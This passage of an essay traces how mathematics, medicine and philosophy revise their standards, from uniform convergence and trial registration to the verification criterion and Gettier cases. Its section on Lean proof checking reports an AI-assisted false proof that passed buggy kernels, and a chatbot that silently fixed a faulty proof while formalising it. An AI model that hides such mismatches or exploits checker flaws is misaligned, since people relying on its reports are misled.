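| 0.001 | 1.570 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| 0.00001 | 1.571 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

However many terms we take, some points are so close to π that the partial sum there is still near zero. Cauchy's argument needs what is now called uniform convergence, which means that for any margin of error, there is a single n after which the partial sums are within that margin of the limit at every point of the interval. The theorem is true under that condition. Philipp Seidel and George Stokes each found versions of the condition in the late 1840s, and Cauchy published a corrected theorem in 1853. Karl Weierstrass made the distinction between uniform and pointwise convergence a standard part of analysis through his lectures in Berlin.

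The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this episode in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), which is mostly a classroom dialogue about a different theorem. Leonhard Euler had noticed that for solids such as cubes and pyramids, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. But a cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Some students in the dialogue say that this object isn't a real polyhedron, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Others limit the theorem to solids for which it seems safe, such as convex ones, which he called exception-barring. Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof fails. The hollow cube can't be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the proof had relied on an unstated assumption.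 His method adds that assumption to the theorem as a condition. This often produces a useful new concept, and the improved theorem covers all the cases that the proof can handle.

On Lakatos's reading, Abel barred exceptions by restricting himself to power series (sums of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on), where he could prove that the problem did not arise. Seidel looked for the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof, which led to the concept of uniform convergence. Lakatos thought this took until 1847 because mathematicians expected a proof to establish its theorem once and for all, so they did not think of using a counterexample to improve a proof. He later reconsidered Cauchy's part. Cauchy spoke of infinitely small quantities, and if he required the series to converge even at points infinitely close to π, his theorem may have been right.

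The historian Henrik Kragh Sørensen objects to treating Abel's series as a plain refutation. In *Exceptions and Counterexamples* (2005), he places Abel's remark in a period when mathematicians were moving from studying formulas to studying concepts. In the older practice, a theorem described how formulas behave in general, and it could survive failing at a few special values. An exception refuted a theorem only when the theorem was about every object that fell under a definition, such as "continuous function". Euler had obtained the same series in the eighteenth century, and it had not led anyone to doubt their theory of continuity. Sørensen's account fits this fact, which is awkward for any account in which the counterexample alone changed mathematicians' standards.

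The change therefore required both a counterexample and a standard under which it counted. Cauchy's readers could see the fault in his theorem by the standard he announced in 1821, and Abel did, though it was hardly a fault by Euler's standard. Once mathematicians required theorems to hold without exception, they could also use Abel's series to work out where to look for the missing condition, whereas most failed predictions don't show where to look for the error.

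### Controlled trials and replication

For most of medical history, doctors judged a treatment by whether their patients recovered, or at best by whether they did better than earlier patients. But patients may recover because they were less ill to begin with, or feel better because they expect to. In 1799 the English physician John Haygarth tested fashionable metal rods that supposedly drew out disease. He used wooden imitations painted to look like metal, and four of his five patients reported relief. His test used the idea behind blinding, in which patients, and often their doctors, do not know who is getting the real treatment.

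Randomisation helps prevent differences between patients from biasing a trial. Earlier researchers had often given the treatment to every second patient, but a doctor who knew which group came next could decide whom to enrol. In Britain's 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to assign patients to groups and kept the assignments in sealed envelopes. The specialists who read the X-rays did not know which group each patient was in. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given bed rest alone.

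In 1982 Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith gathered trials of six therapies, some randomised and some comparing new patients with past ones. The new therapy looked better in 44 of the 56 trials that used past patients, but in only 10 of the 50 randomised ones. Most of the gap arose because past patients had generally done worse than the untreated patients in randomised trials. A doctor who trusted the old method could understand this result without accepting a new philosophy of medicine. He already agreed that comparing unlike patients was a mistake. His aim was still to find out whether the treatment worked, and the randomised trials showed how poorly the old method served that aim.

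Even in a randomised trial, researchers can measure many outcomes and report whichever one came out well, which is the problem in Mayo's example of the 20 factors. The remedy was registration, in which researchers publicly state their main outcome before they have results. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and from 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

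In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of them registered, only 2 (8 percent) did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so without registration, researchers could have reported more successes.

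This is suggestive, but the study compares two periods and cannot isolate the effect of registration. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over those years, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry funding and a shift away from placebo comparisons, and neither accounted for the decline. Registration also does little unless somebody compares the published results with the registry. In a 2019 study, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes.

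Psychologists approached the same problem by repeating published studies. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a group of 270 authors, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could and samples large enough to be likely to detect the original effects. Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36 percent of the replications. The average effect in the replications was about half as large as in the originals. The replicators subjectively judged that 39 percent of the replications had reproduced the original result.

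Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and colleagues replied in 2016 that the project had underestimated how reliable psychology is. Some replications differed greatly from the original studies, and replications whose plans the original authors had endorsed succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the others. The project's members answered that authors may also be more willing to endorse a replication when they trust their own finding. A later project, Many Labs 5 (2020), tested whether better plans would help. It took ten studies whose original authors had objected to the replication plans, revised the plans with expert review, and ran the old and revised versions in many laboratories. The revised versions did hardly any better. This is good evidence that flawed replication plans were not the main reason those ten replications had failed, though ten studies are too few to show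 whether the same is true across psychology.

Replication rates in more recent work are still low. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15 and 45 percent of 47 biomedical experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. In 2026 Andrew Tyner and colleagues reported that the main findings held up in about half of the 164 papers they tested, which were published across the social and behavioural sciences between 2009 and 2018. Many of these papers predate the reforms, so we cannot tell from these rates whether registration has helped. A well-known 2023 paper claimed that it had, with 86 percent of newly registered findings replicating, but the journal retracted it in 2024. Critics had compared the paper with its registration documents and found that the central analysis had not been registered, although the paper said it had. The benefit for replication remains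 unproven, but registration did allow outsiders to catch the discrepancy, because the original plan was on record.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof once enough competent readers have followed it and found no gap. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes this practice as agreeing on truth by consensus. It works poorly when a proof is too long for readers to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof, relying on long computer calculations, that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was right. Hales then led a project to have a computer check every logical step, and completed it in 2014.

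Many mathematicians now check proofs with a programming language called Lean. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. Until recently, writing this code took people months or years. Now AI systems write most of the code for some projects, and they write proofs faster than anyone can read them.

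On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was supplying Lean versions of many of the proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, these covered about 42 percent of the main results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one undermined two others. None of the three had Lean code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*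 adds that the company revised another 14.

When Lean accepts a proof, we have very good reason to think that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel works. It does not always work. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a programming mistake in the kernel, with no flaw in the underlying logic. De Moura's team had a fix ready within an hour of the report. More worryingly, the false proof had also passed a slightly outdated version of an independent kernel because of a separate bug. People trust a second kernel because two programs are unlikely to contain the same accidental mistake. That reasoning is weaker when a capable AI system searches for anything the kernels will accept, since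 it may find a different mistake in each and combine them.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one for which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a proof of consistency under close human supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof, so some circularity remains. The developers reduced the risk further by adding a version written in another programming language, because that version is unlikely to share faults in Lean's compiler.

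Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the theorem people meant to prove. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though no one could prove it. For harder theorems, a reader may have to check thousands of lines of definitions to confirm that the statement is right. The same post reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked" would have been misled. Four days after the release,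 *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A correct formal statement still does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to turn a faulty proof about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The proof wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times'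 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

Lean would never accept a proof of Cauchy's theorem as modern readers understand his 1821 wording. But an AI system asked to formalise it could write "uniformly convergent" for "convergent" and produce a proof that passes. Nobody would then learn that Cauchy had left out a condition unless they compared the code with his text. Used carefully, formalisation can expose such gaps. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran an AI tool on their own paper about neural causal models. The tool proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, although neither was a main result.

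Mathematicians could see, even by their old standard of having people check proofs, that referees miss errors and cannot keep up with hundreds of manuscripts. Proof-checking software has drawn attention to the problem and offers a partial remedy. But the old standard also promoted understanding, because a reader who checked a proof usually learned why the theorem was true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in it. No human can read the whole proof, so accepting it means giving up the requirement that some person has followed the argument. A mathematician who thinks understanding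 is the point of a proof could accept every result of the checker and still refuse to give up that requirement.

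## When has philosophy abandoned or reformed its own methods?

Philosophers have changed their standards too, usually without an experiment to settle the question. They may abandon a method because somebody refutes it, because a rival method does the same job better, or because they lose interest. If the cause is mostly lost interest, the change could easily be drift. Three episodes since the 1930s show a mixture of all these causes.

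### The verification criterion

The logical positivists of the Vienna Circle hoped to end disputes in metaphysics by showing that the disputants were not making claims at all. On their view, a sentence has factual meaning only if experience could count for or against it. They made an exception for analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean. A. J. Ayer popularized the idea in English with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). His example of nonsense was "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress", since nobody can imagine an observation that would bear on it.

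Defining "could count" proved very hard. If observations must be able to prove a sentence, then "arsenic is poisonous" is meaningless, because no finite number of poisonings establishes a law. If observations must be able to refute it, then "there is at least one red swan" is meaningless. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, explains that even if either proof or refutation is enough, the standard still excludes "for every question, there is an answer", which no finite set of observations can prove or refute.

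Ayer therefore required only that a sentence, combined with other premises, imply an observation statement that those premises do not imply by themselves. Isaiah Berlin noticed that every sentence meets this requirement. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together imply "this is red".

In the second edition (1946), Ayer restricted the extra premises. A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it implies another that they do not imply alone. A statement is indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it implies a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not imply alone. These other premises must each be analytic, directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable, so Berlin's conditional no longer qualifies automatically.

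The logician Alonzo Church defeated this version in a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). He needed three observation statements, none of which implies another. Suppose they are "the kettle is hot", "the cup is blue" and "the cat is asleep". We can combine them with "the Absolute is lazy" as follows:

*Either the kettle is not hot and the cup is blue, or the cat is asleep and the Absolute is not lazy.*

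Suppose we observe that the kettle is hot. This rules out the first half of the compound, so the second half must be true, which means the cat is asleep. A hot kettle does not by itself imply a sleeping cat, so the compound is directly verifiable and Ayer has to allow it as a premise.

Suppose instead that the Absolute is lazy. This rules out the second half of the compound, so the first half must be true, and the cup is blue. If the compound alone does not imply that the cup is blue, then we have used "the Absolute is lazy" to derive a new observation statement from a permitted premise, so it is indirectly verifiable and therefore meaningful.

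Church also had to consider statements for which the compound alone implies that the cup is blue. Each half of the compound must then imply it, so "the Absolute is not lazy" and "the cat is asleep" would together imply that the cup is blue. Since "the cat is asleep" does not imply this alone, the denial would be directly verifiable.

We can put any statement in place of "the Absolute is lazy", so either that statement or its denial passes Ayer's test. The University of Notre Dame notes also assume that the denial of a directly verifiable statement is always indirectly verifiable, and conclude that every statement passes. Either result is a problem for Ayer, because he wanted to exclude statements about the Absolute altogether.

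Carl Hempel, a logical empiricist, reviewed the repairs in a 1950 article that Ayer later reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism*. He noted that Ayer's revised rule also admits any conjunction of a meaningful sentence with a meaningless one, because the conjunction implies everything the meaningful sentence does. He thought it useless to keep looking for a test based on what individual sentences imply about observations, and proposed that a sentence has meaning if we can translate it into a language built from observational terms. This proposal had trouble with words like "temperature". Suppose we define "this has a temperature of 20 degrees" as "if a thermometer touches this, it reads 20". In standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so an object that no thermometer is touching would have every temperature at once. Hempel discussed ways around this,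 but in a later postscript he gave up on translation too. He concluded that empirical meaning belongs to whole systems of sentences and comes in degrees, and that philosophers would do better to study how simple, predictive and well confirmed a theory is.

Critics also charged that the criterion fails its own test. It doesn't seem to be analytic, and no observation could confirm it, so by its own standard it is meaningless. Hempel replied that it is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", and so is neither true nor false. We should judge it by how well it fits the sentences we already understand and whether it helps us build a good theory of knowledge. Melogno (2014), in *Verificationism and Self-Refutation*, also argues that the logical empiricists had answers good enough to survive the charge. Hempel's defence is fair, but it weakens the criterion against metaphysics, because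 a metaphysician can simply decline a proposal, whereas she would need to answer a claim that her sentences are nonsense.

So philosophers refuted the exact formulations by standards the positivists shared. Ayer had asked for precision and accepted logic, so he had to accept Church's proof. This is about as clear a case of self-correction as philosophy offers. But most philosophers stopped working on the criterion long before anyone had shown that no version could succeed. When the broadcaster Bryan Magee asked Ayer in the 1970s about the defects of logical positivism, Ayer answered that the most important was that "nearly all of it was false". Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he continued to believe that meaning and evidence are closely connected. Lutz (2013) argues in *Criteria of Empirical Significance* that many of the proposed criteria,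 including Ayer's, fit together into a coherent whole. Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, derives a new version from assumptions about probability, although its verdicts depend on the language and the probabilities one chooses.

### Ordinary language and Gettier's cases

In Oxford after the Second World War, Gilbert Ryle, J. L. Austin and others hoped to solve philosophical problems by examining how people ordinarily use words. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle observed that we normally ask whether an action was voluntary only when it seems to have been somebody's fault. He thought that philosophers who ask whether all our actions are voluntary have stretched the word and so created a puzzle about free will.

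Gilbert Ryle wrote that people ordinarily call an action "voluntary" only when it ought not to have been done. But J. L. Austin wrote that a person may make a gift voluntarily, and there is nothing wrong with giving. In 1958 the philosopher Benson Mates pointed out that these two leading experts on ordinary usage disagreed about a common word, and that neither had collected any evidence. Stanley Cavell replied that native speakers do not usually need evidence about what they say, because they are the source of that evidence. That may be true of each speaker, but it doesn't tell us which one to believe when two speakers disagree.

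Paul Grice, who had worked alongside Austin, found a deeper fault. In lectures at Harvard in 1967, he distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by choosing to say it. If I tell you that Ann is in the kitchen or the garden, you will assume that I don't know which. But I can add, without contradicting myself, that I do know and am not telling you, so my ignorance isn't part of what the sentence means. Similarly, "he ate his breakfast voluntarily" sounds odd because it suggests that somebody had doubted it, but it may still be true. Ryle's observation about usage therefore doesn't show that philosophers misuse the word when they apply it to ordinary actions.

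Grice refuted the common inference from "we wouldn't say that" to "that isn't true". He used Austin's kind of evidence, so ordinary-language philosophers could recognise the mistake. The movement also declined because Austin died in 1960, formal theories of meaning offered more systematic explanations of language, and younger philosophers went back to metaphysics. They kept Austin's account of how people do things by speaking, such as promising or warning. In *Iterative Explication*, Catherine Elgin gives another reason why the method could not have been enough. Everyday concepts are vague, so an accurate description of them will be vague too, and philosophers often need something more precise. Philosophers mostly moved on from Ryle's claim that some philosophical problems come from stretching words beyond their ordinary use, though nobody showed in general that it was wrong.

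Another kind of conceptual analysis aimed at definitions. Under one popular definition, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it. In a three-page paper from 1963, Edmund Gettier described a case in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but almost all philosophers who read the paper agreed that he does not know it.

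Analysts required a definition to fit every possible case, so they regarded a single such story as a refutation. Many tried adding a condition. One early suggestion was that knowledge must not rest on a false belief, such as Smith's belief that Jones will get the job. In 1976 Alvin Goldman published a case in which Henry looks at a real barn and believes that it is one, without knowing that the district is full of barn fronts built to fool travellers. Henry doesn't seem to rely on any false belief, but many readers deny that he knows he is seeing a barn. In the same paper, Goldman replaced the causal theory of knowledge he had defended in 1967.

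In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why repairs to the definition of knowledge kept failing. She argued that counterexamples can be built for any definition that requires true belief plus a further condition, if a false belief can meet that condition, however rarely. The method is to take such a false belief and add luck that makes it true. For example, Mary sees a man in her husband's chair and believes that her husband is in the room, but the man is his brother. If her husband is also in the room, in a corner she can't see, her belief is true and meets every requirement, but she still doesn't know that he is there. Requiring a condition that guarantees truth would avoid the problem, but then we may have to say that people know much less than we thought.

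In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson proposed that we stop trying to define knowledge and instead use it to explain other things, such as evidence. Many philosophers stopped expecting a definition but kept testing theories against imagined cases. In 2003, Brian Weatherson questioned even that. He argued that if the old definition is simple and fits nearly everything else, perhaps we should keep it and overrule our judgment about Smith. Lakatos's students did something similar when they refused to call the hollow cube a polyhedron. Most philosophers have not followed Weatherson, but his argument shows that Gettier refuted the definition only for people who trusted their judgments about cases. The search for definitions lost support mainly because forty years of repairs had produced so little.

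### Testing the judgments themselves

Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked in 2001 whether everybody makes those judgments. Stich had already attacked reflective equilibrium, and he suspected that philosophers were studying the habits of their own culture. The three gave students at Rutgers University a version of Gettier's story. Bob knows that Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he believes that she drives an American car. Unknown to him, somebody has stolen the Buick and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. They asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

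| Students' background | Number | "Really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

If these differences were real, philosophers would need a reason to prefer the Western answer. The study became a founding work of experimental philosophy, which uses psychological methods to investigate philosophical judgments. But two of the groups had only 23 people each.

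Other researchers could not reproduce the result. In 2013, Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar used other Gettier stories and found no such ethnic differences. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the story about the car word for word, with about two and a half times as many East Asian participants, and found no difference. Hamid Seyedsayamdost also found none. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. In one of their stories, a man hears that a hospital has admitted his wife. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. Participants in all four countries tended to deny that he knew she was in hospital. The team later extended the work to 24 sites and 17 languages, and again found that people widely share Gettier's judgment.

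Culture may matter more in judgments about names. In 2004 Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich gave about 40 students at Rutgers and a similar number in Hong Kong a story that Saul Kripke had used to argue against a theory of names. In the story, a man called Gödel is famous only for a theorem that he stole from someone called Schmidt. The researchers asked whom people are talking about when they use Gödel's name but know nothing else about him. The Hong Kong students were more likely to answer Schmidt, and later studies have often found the same difference.

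Florian Cova and colleagues tested the field's overall reliability. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70 percent of the replications succeeded, roughly twice the rate in the psychology project that repeated 100 studies. Most of the 40 studies measured how people's answers changed when the details of a story changed, and such studies tend to find larger effects than comparisons between groups of people. The rate is therefore weak evidence about cultural differences, and the 2001 study was too early to be included. Joshua Knobe has argued that philosophical judgments vary surprisingly little between groups, but Stich and Machery reply that he has overlooked many studies that found variation.

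There is also evidence that professional philosophers' judgments are unreliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral puzzles to 324 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other people. The order of the puzzles affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as other people's. It even affected whether the philosophers later endorsed a general moral principle, which suggests that arbitrary details of presentation can influence people's standards as well as their judgments about particular cases.

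Experimental philosophers refuted their own most famous finding, with Stich's help, which counts in favor of the new method. They have not refuted the older method of arguing from imagined cases, which most philosophers still use. But philosophers now have evidence about which cases people agree on, and Mates's complaint about "voluntary" has a practical answer.

### Progress by refinement

Elgin thinks that philosophers make progress by repeatedly refining their concepts, standards and methods against one another. Her model is the invention of the thermometer, as the historian Hasok Chang describes it. Investigators began with cases that nearly everyone agreed were hot or cold, and built crude instruments that matched most of them. They used these instruments to decide some unclear cases, then built better instruments using the larger set of clear cases. No step was circular, because investigators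 tested each instrument against different judgments from the ones they later used it to correct.

Elgin's philosophical example is John Locke's account of what makes someone the same person over time. It can't be having the same body, because people grow. It can't be having the same soul either, since if souls can move between bodies, Socrates and Cesare Borgia might have shared one. Being the same living organism allows for growth, but would include a human being who never had any more reason than a parrot. Locke settled on continuity of consciousness, and by then he had also worked out that he wanted the concept in order to hold people responsible for what they had done. His answer has a well-known fault. Jane at 80 may remember being 40, and at 40 she remembered being 20, but at 80 she remembers nothing of being 20. Locke's test makes her the same person from 20 to 40 and from 40 to 80,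 but not from 20 to 80, which is impossible if the relation is identity. Elgin replies that we still don't have to start again, because we know why the earlier answers failed.

Eric Dietrich denies that any of this is progress. In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), he imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where the physics lecture baffles him but the metaphysics class does not. David Chalmers grants that philosophers have made some progress, but in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) he argues that they have not converged on the truth about the big questions the way scientists often have. In a 2009 survey he ran with David Bourget, 931 philosophers answered 30 such questions. The only answer with more than 80 percent support was that there is an external world and we can know about it.

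Elgin and Chalmers are measuring different things, and philosophy does better by her measure. Even by his, philosophers have converged on some negative results. Hardly anyone now defends Ayer's 1946 formula, and few defend the definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked. But Elgin's test of improvement has a problem. It requires that different people get the same results when they apply a criterion, and that those results seem plausible given what they already believe. A group that shares a mistake could meet both conditions while refining the mistake. The makers of thermometers had some protection against this, because the liquid in the tube rose or fell regardless of what they believed. Elgin accepts that philosophers have no such instrument. They have logic, which was enough to refute Ayer's formula, and judgments about cases, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman shifted by changing the order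 of the questions.

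## Can new standards be judged by the standards they replace?

Anyone deciding whether to adopt a new standard of reasoning needs some standard to decide by. If she uses her old standard and the new one passes, the old one still seems to govern her reasoning, and any fault she can't detect with it may carry over. If the new standard fails and she adopts it anyway, her choice looks arbitrary. *The Problem of Rational Theory-Choice* describes this dilemma in science, which arises when one theory does better by one set of standards, its rival by another, and no higher set decides between them. Le Sage's theory of gravity, for example, was acceptable if a hypothesis only has to fit observations, but not under Newton's rule. The same dilemma arises for self-modifying AI systems, and logicians have studied when such a system could prove that its successor is trustworthy.

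The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it sounds, because an old standard can support a change without limiting everything that follows. Doctors who wanted to compare like with like had good reason, by that standard, to adopt randomised trials, and the trials then led them to reject many comparisons they had once accepted. But a standard's support means little if it could never have supported a rival, and some standards always favour themselves.

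### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis considered someone who wants an accurate method of reasoning from evidence but needs a method to estimate how accurate any method is. He compared her to a shopper who finds that each consumer magazine has published a ranking of consumer magazines. In Lewis's terms, a method recommends the methods it estimates to be most accurate, and it is immodest if it recommends itself.

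A weather forecast shows how this works. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. If a forecaster thinks that the probability of rain is p, the penalty she expects for announcing q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she always expects her own probability to score best. The table shows this for p = 0.7, along with a measure that uses the distance instead of its square.

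| Announced probability | Expected penalty (squared distance) | Expected penalty (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A colleague who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for his own forecast and 0.25 for the forecaster's 0.7. Both can accept the Brier score and still each expect a lower penalty for their own forecast. Scoring herself by her own probabilities will never give the forecaster a reason to change them. She needs new evidence, such as a record showing that it rained on only half the days to which she gave 70 percent, or a second standard that her forecast fails.

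The other measure does favor a change, but a bad one. By that measure, she should announce that rain is certain. If she came to believe that it was, she would expect no penalty for saying so, and the measure would therefore give her no reason to change back.

Lewis thought that what he called "stable trust" in a method requires the method to be immodest, meaning that it rates no rival as more accurate than itself. If you trust a method that does rate a rival as more accurate, you should follow it and switch to the rival. But he also thought immodesty was far too easy to achieve, since a fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether it is reliable may well see the answer "yes".

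Lewis tested this condition on a family of methods devised by Carnap. To estimate how common each kind of thing is, these methods add an imaginary sample of λ things, divided equally among the kinds, to the real sample. If 8 of 10 balls are white and λ is 2, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. Setting λ to 0 gives Reichenbach's straight rule. Like Carnap, Lewis measured accuracy by the estimates' average squared error, and he proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given sample. When the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that value is 0, so someone using it who had seen a single white ball would be certain that the next ball is white.

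His formula also implies that a reasoner could get there by small steps. Suppose there are ten balls, each black or white, and she has seen none of them. If she begins with λ = 2, her method recommends switching to 1.5. The method with λ = 1.5 recommends about 1.2, which leads to about 0.9, and so on towards 0. The probability she gives to two particular balls being the same colour rises from two thirds towards certainty, although she still hasn't looked at any. The result is absurd, even though the method she was using at each step supported the change.

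Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and rejected both this result and Carnap's measure of accuracy, because the measure led to clearly unreasonable conclusions. He used his judgment about a case to correct a standard whose fault he could not have found by applying the standard itself.

### The driver who trusts her fuel gauge

The fortune-teller's mistake is self-vindication. Philosophers have worked out what is wrong with it partly through a more ordinary example, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000 and Michael Titelbaum discusses in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to believe so. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. She does the same with every later reading. After many days, she infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable, although she has never checked the tank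 in any other way.

Circularity alone may not make her reasoning fail, because we also have to use our senses to establish that our senses have usually been right. In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) was mostly optimistic that such beliefs can be justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that on his account the circularity is harmless, provided we can be justified in believing what we see without first being justified in believing that sight is reliable.

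Titelbaum thinks Roxanne has a more specific problem. She knows before she starts that she will count every reading in the gauge's favour and none against it. He calls this a no-lose investigation, and argues that no correct theory of justification should let her gain support for a conclusion this way. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent some convincing ones. Even if every story is true, the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard similar stories anyway.

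This explains why Roxanne's reasoning is worse than ordinary circularity. A woman who reads a distant sign and then walks up to it relies on her eyes both times, but the second look could show that she misread it, which is also what Mayo required of a severe test. The check is still limited, because if she can't distinguish red from green, the sign will look the same colour to her from any distance.

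David Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that Roxanne goes wrong much earlier, because with no reason to trust the gauge she was never justified in believing that the tank was full. This seems right about gauges, since she could have checked the tank with a dipstick. The argument is much harder to apply to all of a person's reasoning, because she would need grounds for trusting her reasoning before she had done any. Titelbaum's condition is more useful to someone revising her standards. She may have to rely on a standard while she examines it, but she can still ask whether the examination could have counted against it.

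### Kuhn's challenge

The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the dilemma famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He thought scientists usually work within a paradigm, a body of concepts, model solutions and standards that they absorb in training. In a revolution they replace it, and each side argues from its own paradigm. Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. One of his examples was the dispute over phlogiston. Chemists who believed in it could say that metals resemble one another because they all contain it. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory accounted for changes in weight but gave up this explanation. Chemists who thought their science should explain the qualities of substances could reasonably consider this a serious loss.

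According to *Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn's idea became tied to a historical relativism that many philosophers have tried to refute or overcome. Kuhn protested that "incommensurable" did not mean "incomparable". In remarks quoted in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, he said that scientists have reasons for choosing theories, but that these reasons work as values, which people can share but apply differently.

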